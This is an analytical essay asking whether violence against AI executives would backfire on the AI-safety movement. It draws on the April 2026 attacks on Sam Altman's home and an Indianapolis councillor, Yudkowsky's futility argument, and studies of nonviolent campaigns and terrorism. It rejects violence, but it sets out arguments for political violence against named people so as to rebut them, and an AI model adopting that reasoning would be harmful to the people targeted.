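# Would violence backfire on the AI-safety movement? The strategic argument and the evidence for it

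## The claim and the attacks that prompted it

The AI-safety movement is a collection of groups and individuals who campaign to slow, stop or regulate advanced artificial intelligence because they fear a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. It has no single organisation or membership. Its best-known groups reject violence, and their supporters usually give a strategic reason as well as a moral one: attacks on AI researchers or executives would not stop the technology and would damage the cause. Critics could use an attack to discredit everyone who warns about AI, and governments could use it to justify a crackdown on dissent. Officials might also start to treat AI as a security threat, outside ordinary politics (political scientists call this securitisation), which would reduce public oversight and make international agreements harder to reach.

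That argument contains two claims. The futility claim is that attacks would not slow AI development, and the backfire claim is that they would leave the movement further from its goals than before. Either could be true without the other. An attack might change nothing at all, which would make it futile but not a backfire. It might also delay one company by a few months but lose the movement years of goodwill among legislators, in which case it would have slowed AI a little and still backfired. Evidence that attacks rarely achieve their aims therefore supports the futility claim but doesn't settle the backfire claim.

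Until 2026 most of this was hypothetical. Then, within seven days in April, somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, a man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two other people allegedly fired shots at Altman's house. The evidence about motive differs a great deal between the three incidents, and the incendiary attack is the only one where any of it points to a fear of human extinction.

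### The groups and what they fear

The campaigners fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in practically every field, which several leading companies say they are trying to build. Engineers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data and feedback rather than writing out their aims line by line, and they cannot yet inspect a trained system to confirm what it will pursue in a new situation. People can notice and correct faults in a weak system, but a system that plans better than its makers and pursues something incompatible with human survival might resist correction, and there might be no second chance. Competition between companies and between states gives each developer a reason to continue despite the risk. Many AI researchers think this outcome is unlikely or preventable, but the campaigners think the risk is too large to take.

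Five organisations come up repeatedly in the arguments about violence, and they are quite different from one another.

- PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants an international agreement to halt the training of the most powerful systems until developers can show that they are safe, and its volunteers hold demonstrations and lobby politicians.
- PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded, is a separate American organisation with much the same demand.
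- Stop AI is a smaller group from the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members practise civil disobedience and have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The group has had a policy of nonviolence from the start, though a former leader, Sam Kirchner, alarmed other campaigners in 2025 when he disappeared after reportedly hinting at violence.
- The Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy non-profit, organised the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months.
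- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley spent most of its history on the technical problem of making superintelligence safe. Its leaders came to think that nobody would solve the problem in time, and they now argue for an international halt.

A critic who blames "the movement" for an attack is therefore blaming lobbyists, researchers and people who sit down in doorways, all at once.

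### Two definitions of violence

Campaigners and their critics do not always mean the same thing by violence. The narrow definition covers only physical attacks on people. The broader one, which Stop AI uses, also covers forceful attacks on property, such as arson. The choice makes little practical difference for PauseAI, because it rules out all lawbreaking.

A good argument for the narrow definition is that hurting a person is much worse than breaking a window, and English has no other common word for the worse act. A definition that covers both makes it harder to say which one somebody committed.

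Campaigners who prefer the broader definition argue that many people already count the destruction of property as violence, and that a movement the public sees as violent will not repair its image by disputing the definition. They also argue that attacks on property can escalate. The law commonly allows people to use proportionate force to defend what they own, so a raid on a building can turn into a fight even if the intruders didn't plan one. Attacks on property can also injure bystanders. Activists linked to the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental network, set fire to buildings, which seems hard to do without some risk to human life.

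The broader definition needs a limit, or it would count even putting a sticker on a lamp post as violence. Its defenders use force as the test. Graffiti damages a wall, but few people would call the person who sprayed it violent. Some acts will still be hard to classify as either vandalism or violence.

Of these reasons, reputation matters most to the backfire claim, because most of the harm the claim predicts depends on what other people think. If voters, journalists and police treat a burnt gate as violence, the movement faces the political consequences of violence, however the activists define it.

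### Indianapolis, 6 April

On 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had spoken in favour of a data-centre project. *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, an AFP report in the Straits Times, adds that those responsible left a note reading "no data centres". It names no suspect.

The note is fairly good evidence that the data centre was the grievance, but poor evidence of anything more. People oppose data centres because of electricity prices, water use, noise and the loss of land, and some oppose them because they dislike AI in general. The note's three words don't show which of these motives applied, and they don't mention extinction. No public evidence connects the shooting to the AI-safety movement.

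### The attack on Sam Altman's home, 10 April

The incident that set off most of the argument came four days later. According to an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns before dawn on 10 April. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Later that morning, according to the affidavit, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, and security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place.

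Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to the state charges that followed. The affidavit is one side's account, and Villalobos wrote that she included only the facts needed to show probable cause, the standard for an arrest warrant.

The affidavit addresses motive directly. Officers say Moreno-Gama was carrying a three-part document that he had apparently written himself, and he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day. In the first part, which is titled "Your Last Warning" and bears his name, the writer states that he "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, says that someone who urges others to kill must set the example, and lists the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The second part, headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discusses the danger of AI to humanity. The third is a letter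 to Altman in case he survived.

If the document is genuine, the attacker wrote down the link to extinction himself, so nobody has to infer it from his reading or his acquaintances. But the public has seen only the fragments that investigators chose to quote, and no trial has tested them.

Moreno-Gama had contact with two AI-safety groups, but neither describes him as part of its organisation. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the group. He had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". Valerie Sizemore, a co-founder of Stop AI, told AFP that he had asked on her group's Discord server whether he could discuss violence against AI founders. Moderators told him that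 such posts would get him banned, and he never came back. Both groups have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from the accused, but their accounts are specific and could be checked against the chat records.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told AFP that talk of "existential risk", rather than worries about jobs or the environment, had radicalised Moreno-Gama. The headings in the document are consistent with her view that his worry was existential risk, but they do not show that the rhetoric caused the attack, since many people have encountered the same rhetoric without attacking anyone. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, objected to calling such attackers "lone wolves" because, he said, they belong to a digital ecosystem. He connected the recent violence to the vandalism of Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025.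 AFP found no demonstrable ties between the attacks and no claim of affiliation with any shared organisation.

San Francisco police have considered whether Moreno-Gama had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, relayed a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that officers were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel to request a late checkout two days before the attack. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and Maxwell reported no second arrest.

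### The gunfire of 12 April and the threats reported in July

The shooting at the same address happened two days after the fire. ABC News (2026) reported on 14 April that police had arrested two people for allegedly firing shots at Altman's house, and described this as a separate incident. The report gives no motive and does not link the two people to Moreno-Gama, a campaign group or any view about AI. Altman is famous and very rich, so he could have been targeted for other reasons. The only evidence of a connection is the suggestive timing, so the shooting should not count as an example of violence over AI risk unless better evidence turns up.

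The Hindustan Times, which carried the *Wall Street Journal*'s July article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), summarised it as describing a rise in violent threats against AI companies that was spilling over into real security incidents. Rory Moran, who oversees executive security at the firm United Security, had already told AFP in the spring of "a clear uptick" in demand from technology companies. However, Moran's firm sells that protection, and demand for guards reflects worry as much as danger.

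People are also hostile to AI for different reasons, including lost jobs, data centres, dislike of billionaires and fear of extinction. A rise in total threats therefore doesn't show how much of the hostility comes from people who share the AI-safety movement's beliefs.

### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions. The federal one began on 13 April with charges of attempting to damage or destroy property with an explosive and possessing an unregistered firearm. The federal statute that Villalobos cites counts an incendiary device as a firearm. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, states that the explosives charge carries five to 20 years in prison, that the firearm charge carries up to 10, and that he is presumed innocent.

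The US Attorney, Craig Missakian, said in the press release that his office will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or to coerce officials. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that Missakian was treating it as domestic terrorism, which is more definite than his statement. Neither federal charge is a terrorism offence.

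California's charges are heavier. They include attempted arson and, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026), two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. América TeVé's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* adds attempted criminal threats and gives a possible sentence of 19 years to life. As of early May, the authorities had not said whether Altman was home during the attack.

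On 5 May Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had told reporters in April that Moreno-Gama has autism and a history of mental illness, that he was in an acute mental health crisis at the time, and that the case was "a property crime at best". His parents also described a recent crisis and said they had been trying to get him treatment. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that the evidence shows an intent to kill and that she would bring the same case if the victim were any other San Franciscan.

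The lawyers are arguing over roughly the question that separates the two definitions of violence. The attack damaged a gate, so it was violent under the broader definition whatever its purpose. Under the narrow definition, much depends on whether Moreno-Gama was trying to hurt someone.

The defence has not denied that AI worried him, but it disagrees with the prosecution about his intent and state of mind. Ward, quoted in SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026), said that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI to humanity, and she attributed his actions to the crisis, not to "any desire to harm". A finding of psychosis would not erase the link to ideas about extinction, since an ill person's fears can draw on ideas in circulation. But it would make the case much weaker evidence that those ideas alone lead people to violence.

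The judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. By 8 July the court had heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, in which a California judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant undergoes treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She now described his condition during the attack as acute psychosis and said he was receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had ruled on whether he did what prosecutors allege or on his intent.

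## The argument as its advocates state it

Campaigners had been making the strategic case against violence for years before Moreno-Gama's arrest, usually in reply to people who asked why anyone who truly feared extinction would use only peaceful methods. Most of them don't separate the claim that violence would be futile from the claim that it would backfire, because both lead to the same advice, but the two claims need different evidence.

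The futility claim is about the AI industry, and testing it means finding out whether companies trained and released their systems later than they otherwise would have, and whether rivals made up for any lost work. The backfire claim is about politics, so the relevant evidence is opinion polls, the fate of bills, who still gets meetings with legislators, and how the police treat campaigners who had nothing to do with the attack. Both tests require an estimate of what would have happened without the attack, which is hard to get. AI companies change their release dates for many reasons, so a delay of a few weeks caused by an attack might go undetected.

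### Why attacks would not stop AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at length after the attack on Altman's home that violence would be futile. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods, so he has more need than most to explain why violence would not help.

He first contrasts superintelligence with cigarette smoke, which harms people near the smoker, so a city or a country can deal with it through its own laws. A superintelligence in one country could kill people in all the others, and a ban that left out only Iceland would still allow data centres there to produce one. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a data centre abroad could kill them just as easily. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar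 rules.

An attacker has an even harder problem, because one person or company is only a small part of the industry. Most of Yudkowsky's examples of this are nonviolent. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided that the work was too dangerous and tried to shut his laboratory, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research altogether, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cannot meet demand, so competitors would buy the chips that a ruined company had planned to buy. No single researcher holds the key discovery either, and somebody else would make a different advance a few months later.

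Yudkowsky also argues that slowing AI a little would not save a proportionate number of lives. Many campaigns get results roughly in proportion to their efforts. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, keeps its carbon dioxide out of the air and leaves the world very slightly cooler. But if 5% of AI research ended, he thinks everyone would still die, a little later. He expects the delay to be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and losing some does not slow the others to the same degree. If superintelligence were ten years away, he would expect a delay of less than six months.

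He concludes that the strength of somebody's fear makes no difference to whether violence would help. Whether a parent is 10% or 99.9% sure that a child has terminal cancer, killing puppies won't cure it.

The point about proportion is weaker than it seems, because a delay that saves nobody by itself may still be worth having if people use the time well. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of only six months in its open letter, so campaigners can hardly call a few months worthless. They can argue that an attack would not delay development even that long, which depends on how replaceable people and companies are, or that it would lose them the political support they need to use the time, which is the backfire claim. Yudkowsky's evidence that companies are replaceable is decent, since the shortage of chips suggests that rivals are waiting to expand. His claim that individuals are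 replaceable is a plausible guess, and he gives no example of a laboratory that lost an important researcher and carried on at the same speed.

The pseudonymous blogger nablatheta also calls violence ineffective in *Terrorism is bad actually*. One reader replied by asking whether, if international cooperation is hopeless and the danger is close, violence could at least give people another month or two of ordinary life. The reader found the thought uncomfortable and saw honour in not acting on it. Nothing suggests that an attack would cause such a delay. The question also leaves out the harm to victims, and it assumes that cooperation has already failed, when an attack could itself make it fail.

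Some readers who agreed with Yudkowsky about violence objected that his reasoning seemed to condemn lawful local campaigns as well. He does think a state ban on data centres would achieve little beyond keeping electricity cheaper there. But a local law, unlike an arson attack, can win allies and give other governments a text to copy.

### Force by law and force by individuals

Critics often point out that Yudkowsky himself wants somebody to use force. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and ever since, people have accused him of calling for violence. He admits that laws depend on force, and in an earlier reply, which *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces, he credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit it.

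He argues that force in a well-run state, unlike individual violence, is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a few authorities whose rules an ordinary person can learn, so someone who pays their taxes knows that the state won't shoot them over taxes. The rules may be unjust, but even a peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest and gets little in return knows how to stay safe. An AI researcher cannot look up which individuals have decided to attack people in the field, or what would satisfy them.

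The treaty Yudkowsky wants would use force predictably. Governments would gather the specialised chips that large AI systems need into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. A country that built a secret data centre would get a diplomatic warning and, if it ignored the warning, an attack with conventional weapons. He wants governments to spell this out in advance because he thinks wars often start when one side misreads another's threat. If every country believed the threat, nobody should have to carry it out. In an interview, he once imagined a treaty that the United States and China would enforce with nuclear weapons, but he later withdrew the remark and apologised.

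Someone can therefore consistently support a treaty that armies enforce and oppose an attack on a chief executive. The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that states are the ones whose violence is predictable. One critic's counterexample is the English Civil War, in which Parliament justified using force by citing the rules Charles I had broken. Many governments also use violence arbitrarily, which Yudkowsky partly concedes by saying he is describing an ideal state. Neither point justifies a lone attack, though, because somebody who decides privately whom to punish is unpredictable under any government.

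### The trouble with the puppies

Some people who reject violence think the puppy analogy is too easy. Killing a puppy has no connection with cancer, but an attack on an AI researcher could conceivably affect AI development, because frightened colleagues might stop work. Anyone tempted by violence probably has a story like that in mind and won't recognise themselves in the parent. The analogy is not much use to the friend one critic described, who refused to believe that superintelligence was possible because he felt that if he did, he would want to kill the people building it.

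The same critic noticed a gap in the futility argument. Replaceability is a good objection to an attack on one person, but it does not address large-scale organised violence. The critic considers such a campaign a fantasy, because thousands of people would have to agree to mass murder without any of them going to the police. An international ban also needs very wide agreement, but its supporters can work openly and build up to it through smaller laws. Anyone who dismisses the ban as unrealistic should therefore find the violent campaign even less realistic.

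That comparison supports the futility claim better than the puppy example does, because in it violence could frighten people and still have no plausible way of bringing about a halt. But it shows only that violence is impractical. The critic also considers violence immoral, but set that objection aside to reason with someone who thinks the stakes outweigh everything else. The guess about fear could also easily be wrong. Frightened executives might work faster or more secretly, in which case an attack would harm the campaigners' cause.

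### Three ways an attack could set the movement back

People who argue that violence would backfire list well over a dozen kinds of damage, from cancelled meetings to a generation of cautious researchers choosing another field. They say that even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 98% should care about the damage, because 99% would be worse. Most of these harms fit into three causal chains: credibility, repression and securitisation.

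#### Credibility

Advocates argue that an attack would damage the movement's credibility, starting with the news coverage. Reporters would cover the suspect, the victim and the police, and leave out the arguments about AI. People who knew little about AI risk would come to associate it with the attack and dismiss the idea because of who else believes it. Politicians would then avoid the campaigners, leaving regulation to people who worry less about catastrophe. Advocates expect a similar reaction inside the AI companies, where staff would close ranks and treat colleagues with safety concerns as possible security threats.

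nablatheta gives a reason why the public would react like this. Most people want to settle disputes with words, so they punish anyone who breaks that rule: former sympathisers turn against the cause, and the victims become martyrs. Yudkowsky explains why they might punish a whole faction even when its leaders condemn the attack. If they didn't, faction leaders could send out assassins, disown them and enjoy the benefits.

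On this account, the strength of the backlash depends on how many people still hold the norm against violence. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, a newsletter post written within days of the attack, Zvi Mowshowitz fears that fewer do. He refers to polls in which large parts of the public no longer firmly oppose political violence, and to an Instagram comment section that more or less cheered. Instagram commenters are not a representative sample, but if he is right about the polls, the movement might lose less public support after an attack than campaigners expect. Legislators could still react strongly, since they are possible victims themselves.

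If the credibility chain holds, people who hear about an attack should become less favourable to AI regulation than similar people who don't. Disliking the attacker isn't enough, because a voter could despise the attacker, distrust PauseAI and still want strict laws on AI. We would also expect legislators to drop bills or refuse meetings soon afterwards, and newspapers to give less space to the risks themselves. There is already one small piece of evidence against the prediction about companies closing ranks. In the statement Zvi quotes, Altman wrote that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern and that he welcomed good-faith debate, though this is weak evidence of whom OpenAI's managers listen to in private.

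#### Repression

In the repression chain, an attack gives the authorities a reason to act against people who took no part in it. Police and intelligence agencies extend their surveillance to law-abiding groups, and governments seize assets. Payment processors, web hosts and venues drop the same groups to avoid trouble. A movement with no bank account, website or meeting hall cannot campaign much, even if the public still agrees with it. Campaigners would struggle to resist, because they can compete with companies and states in argument but not in force. An opponent could also stage an attack and blame them for it, and they might have no way to prove their innocence.

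Relevant evidence would include investigations of groups with no role in the attack, closed accounts, cancelled bookings, and officials who cite the attack as their reason. A surveillance programme that began before the attack cannot be a result of it, although officials may use the attack to expand the programme. Monitoring alone would show only that the chain had started, because a police analyst who reads PauseAI's public posts has not stopped anyone from lobbying. The evidence would also need to show that groups lost money, members or places to meet.

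#### Securitisation

Securitisation would shift decisions about AI from legislators and regulators to defence agencies, which would make them mostly in classified meetings. Companies would cite the danger to their staff as a reason to keep research secret, cancel outside audits and remove protections for whistleblowers. The public and politicians would then know less about the risks. Advocates add that leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and quick decisions rise in a crisis, and that executives in fear of their lives might rush to finish rather than slow down. They also expect China's government, whose participation any effective treaty needs, to stop dealing with any movement that it associates with violence.

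The start of this chain is doubtful. An attack on an executive gives governments an obvious reason to treat campaigners as a security problem, but that leads to repression of campaigners. It is less clear why an attack would make governments hand decisions about AI systems to defence agencies, which already have stronger reasons to want that control, such as military uses and rivalry with China. Greater secrecy around AI would therefore not be good evidence for the chain by itself. Better evidence would be a government or company that changed its rules on audits or disclosure soon after an attack and cited the attack as the reason.

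### How well supported the chains are

Advocates assert most of these links without evidence. Yudkowsky mentions statistics on the success of nonviolent movements, but those concern whole campaigns and do not test the separate links. Zvi writes that nothing hurts a cause more than violence, which may be true, but he doesn't compare violence with anything else that hurts causes. Some advocates also call the damage permanent, saying that a single attack would probably brand the whole movement as extremist. They could claim only a setback of two or three years, which would be serious enough for people who think they have little time and much easier to demonstrate.

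A long causal chain is less likely to hold than it sounds. If each of four links has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. But an attack could backfire through any of the three chains, and if they were independent and each had those odds, the chance that at least one held would be about 79%. These figures are only an illustration, and the real chains are not independent, since a hostile public makes repression easier. They still show why a good objection to one link leaves most of the backfire claim intact.

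Some of the predictions are also in tension. One is that politicians will avoid the whole subject of AI risk after an attack, and another is that officials will take control of it. Different officials could do both, but a theory that fits either response is hard to refute.

Advocates seldom count possible gains, either. Political scientists call the effect of a movement's extreme wing on its moderate wing the radical flank effect, and it can be helpful, for instance if legislators become more willing to deal with the moderates. Some of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that an attack might also show the public how serious the danger is, much as a hunger strike does. The comparison is poor, because a hunger striker endangers only themselves, and people who hear about a firebombing may conclude that the attacker is deranged. Still, the backfire claim is about the net result, so evidence of some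 harm does not quite prove it.

Yudkowsky argues indirectly that the net result of violence is bad. Some people who want faster AI development taunt campaigners for not being violent. Zvi quotes one who asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI US why she was tweeting rather than bombing a data centre. Yudkowsky reasons that such people would never say this if they thought violence would hurt AI companies more than campaigners. But this shows at most what some hostile strangers believe. Most of the taunts in Zvi's collection read as accusations of cowardice or hypocrisy, which people can enjoy making without any view about who would benefit from an attack.

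### Would people tell the factions apart?

Moros, a software developer who also condemns violence, thinks advocates assume too much guilt by association. He expects any violence to come from a separate faction that would try to distinguish itself from the mainstream. He compares this to environmentalism, which has a few ecoterrorist and "deep green" movements. He considers them clearly distinct from mainstream climate activism and doubts that they have affected it much.

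Other campaigners draw a different lesson from the same history. They argue that a small number of activists, who mostly set fires and drove spikes into trees, were enough to put the word "ecoterrorist" into the language and make environmentalists in general look more extreme than they are. Neither side measures the effect. But the AI-safety movement is much newer and less familiar than environmentalism, so a voter who has never heard of PauseAI would have little else to judge the movement by after news of an attack. And although PauseAI was separate, it still faced some awkward questions in April, when it had to account for Moreno-Gama's posts on its forum.

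Errors in the argument might also go unnoticed, because people who support terrorism are unlikely to come forward and correct an essay against it. One advocate of the argument accepted this criticism. The advocate had asked two AI systems to look for errors, but rejected a suggestion from one of them to include the best case for violence, in case readers took it out of context or suspected that the rest of the essay was a cover for it.

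That is a fair reason for caution, but it exaggerates the problem. Moros and the critic of the puppy analogy both reject violence, and both found weaknesses in the case against violence. Scholars can test the claims without sympathizing with attackers, although a finding that violence fails may be easier to publish.

### Strategic and moral reasons

Someone who says only that violence would fail can sound as if they would approve of violence that worked, and several critics have drawn that conclusion. João Camargo, whom Zvi quotes, called it incoherent to believe that AI leaders will probably cause human extinction and still oppose stopping them by force. Others argue that people who condemn violence cannot really believe their own warnings. Campaigners would be dangerous if they supported violence, but when they reject it, their critics feel free to ignore them.

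Zvi considers the inference absurd. He thinks people talk about effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that attacks are immoral, while the claim that they wouldn't work still needs explaining. In his own post, he gives both reasons and says that violence would be immoral even if it were effective.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on effectiveness because he wants an argument that works on everybody. A moral appeal persuades people who share the morals, but even someone who doesn't share them should care that violence would not work. When people asked whether this meant he would support terrorism that did work, he denied having said so and linked to an old essay of his about why human beings should not let good ends justify bad means. He argues there that people are very good at convincing themselves that their own case is the exception, so someone who has concluded that a particular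 murder would save the world is far more likely to be mistaken than right.

In a discussion of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, one participant predicted that people on its fringes would one day steal to donate the money, or attack those they blamed for existential risks. The participant suggested that the movement change its moral principles. Lucassen replied that this was an instrumental argument for a moral change. He thought the movement should give more prominence to "ethical injunctions", rules that people keep even when their own reasoning seems to favour breaking them.

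nablatheta's moral argument doesn't depend on the result of any particular attack. Everyone thinks their own cause is the most important one, and if they all used violence for it, the agreement to settle disputes by argument would collapse and leave everybody worse off. A commenter replied that dislike of violence is the only real reason why people in AI safety don't bomb data centres. Another called the claim that terrorism fails one of the worst arguments there is, because people stop using the word for anyone who wins and start calling them liberators. If that is right, the record of failure looks worse than it is. An argument from futility alone would then be in trouble whenever a historian found a success, whereas the moral objection would be unaffected.

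But moral language alone doesn't persuade everyone. Zvi writes that political violence is never acceptable, though he accepts the state's use of force to uphold the law. Some of his readers answered that states began in violence and that people may need violence to overthrow a corrupt state. The critic of the puppy analogy thought such absolute statements don't help a reader who suspects that violence might work. That reader needs the strategic argument, and also the moral one in case they think of a clever reason why their own attack would be different.

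The safest course is therefore to say both that violence is wrong and that it is ineffective, though this won't satisfy every critic. Zvi describes people who hear both reasons and then complain that nobody has promised to still condemn violence if it worked.

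## Evidence from past campaigns, terrorism and riots

Campaigners who say that nonviolent movements succeed more often usually rely on *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, who later expanded it into a book that members of Stop AI liked to cite. Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

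Most studies of terrorist groups, civil wars and riots also found that violence did badly. But most of this research tests whether violent groups get what they want, which bears on the futility claim. Research on American riots in the 1960s comes closest to testing the backfire claim, because it measures whether voters moved away from the side the rioters would have preferred.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

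Stephan and Chenoweth define a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political goal. A campaign has recognisable leaders and often a name, so a spontaneous riot doesn't count. Nearly all the campaigns on their list were attempts to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a state, and only about ten had other goals. Stephan and Chenoweth left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement.

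They compiled the two halves of the list differently. For the nonviolent half, they searched the literature on social movements, checked each case against other sources, and asked experts which cases were misclassified or missing. They took most of the violent half from an updated version of the Correlates of War data, which include a civil war only if at least 1,000 people died in battle.

A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. If it won significant concessions short of its goal, such as limited autonomy for a region that wanted independence, it counted as a "limited success". All other campaigns counted as failures, including any still going on in 2006, such as the West Papuan resistance to Indonesia, which began in 1964.

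Stephan and Chenoweth offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, and officials and soldiers are more willing to change sides if the campaign isn't trying to kill them. The second is that a government can easily justify shooting at armed insurgents but often loses support at home and abroad when it shoots at unarmed crowds. The second explanation did fairly well in their tests. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, they estimated that the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. The first did less well. Defections from the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success, but nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether soldiers and police defected. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants may have changed sides instead. Their evidence that nonviolent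 campaigns won more often is therefore better than their evidence about why, which makes it harder to apply the result to a very different kind of movement.

### Problems with the list

"Why Civil Resistance Works" acknowledges the most serious problem with its data, which is that historians tend to write about large, mature campaigns. A peaceful movement that the police crushed in its first month probably isn't on the list. If enough of those are missing, the 53% success rate for nonviolent campaigns is too high.

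To bring the nonviolent success rate down to 26%, the rate for violent campaigns, Stephan and Chenoweth would have to have missed roughly one failed nonviolent campaign for every nonviolent campaign they included. That would be a lot to miss after asking experts to look for omissions, but it is conceivable because small failures leave few records. The threshold of 1,000 deaths also excludes armed groups that the police broke up early. Adding those would lower the violent success rate too, so the two sets of omissions partly offset each other. Nobody can tell from the list how much of the difference in success rates would remain.

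People may also take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed or because their government is unusually brutal, and in either case their odds would have been worse whatever method they chose. Stephan and Chenoweth adjusted for several such differences, including how democratic the government was, whether it used violence and whether foreign states helped either side. They still describe their causal claims as tentative.

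The coding raises another difficulty, which matters more for the AI-safety movement. A campaign counted as nonviolent if it was "primarily or entirely" so. Some movements are hard to classify under that rule, and the paper gives the example of the African National Congress, which used both methods against apartheid in South Africa. But a large peaceful movement with one violent supporter would presumably still count as nonviolent. The 53% and 26% figures compare peaceful movements with armed ones, so they don't measure what happens to a peaceful movement when somebody on its edge attacks a person. Other researchers have studied this, the radical flank effect, with survey experiments.

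### Terrorist groups and their demands

Stephan and Chenoweth cited *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) for the record of terrorism, and did not compare terrorism with nonviolent resistance directly. Abrahms examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He identified 42 policy objectives from the groups' stated aims and rated progress on each as a total success, partial success, limited success or no success.

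Three of the 42 objectives, or 7%, were total or partial successes. Hezbollah twice drove foreign forces out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers gained control of parts of Sri Lanka. If limited successes count too, the rate rises to 17%. Economic sanctions, which scholars regard as a weak way to change a government's policy, worked 34% of the time in a study Abrahms cites for comparison.

He scored the groups generously. He credited terrorism with every success, even if something else, such as a peace process, might have helped, and he didn't mark a group down if its attacks provoked a response that set its cause back. This generosity makes his low success rate more convincing evidence that terrorism is futile. But he deliberately left out the harm that the backfire claim is about, so a group whose attacks ruined its cause would have scored "no success", the same as a group whose attacks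 changed nothing.

The groups' aims made some difference. All three successes were among the eight demands for territory, and groups that wanted to transform or destroy a whole society never succeeded. About a fifth of the demands, such as the demand that two countries cut their ties, fitted neither type, and none of those succeeded either. A demand to ban superintelligence would also fit neither type, although it has little else in common with those demands.

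Abrahms explains the failures with a theory from social psychology. People tend to infer what someone wants from the effects of their actions, so a government that suffers terrorist attacks concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society, whatever they demand. It then sees no point in making concessions. Similarly, if someone used violence to win support for a treaty on AI, the public might remember only that he wanted to kill people.

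Abrahms's sample has two weaknesses. It is small compared with that of RAND, an American research institute, which counted 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006 for a study of how such groups end. It also includes only groups that were still active in 2001. Abrahms used a complete official list to avoid picking out famous victories, and his groups had been active since 1978 on average, which gave them plenty of time to win. But a group that won in 1990 and then disbanded would not be on the list, so studies that start with groups still fighting will probably find too few winners.

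Terrorists may also gain attention and support, which Abrahms did not count, though he accepts that terrorism often attracts both. He gives the example of the Palestinian cause, which rose up the international agenda after a series of attacks in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Eighteen months after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in 1972, the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat to address its General Assembly. Attention helped the Palestinian cause because few foreigners had been discussing it. It would help AI-safety campaigners less, because they were already getting meetings with politicians and could lose them.

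### Rebels with and without terrorism

A 7% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how similar groups did without terrorism. Weak groups with ambitious demands usually lose, so terrorists might fail because they are weak. Abrahms replies that this concedes his point, since a weak group that turns to terrorism still shouldn't expect to win. His reply is fair if the question is whether terrorists win, but it doesn't show that terrorism made their chances worse.

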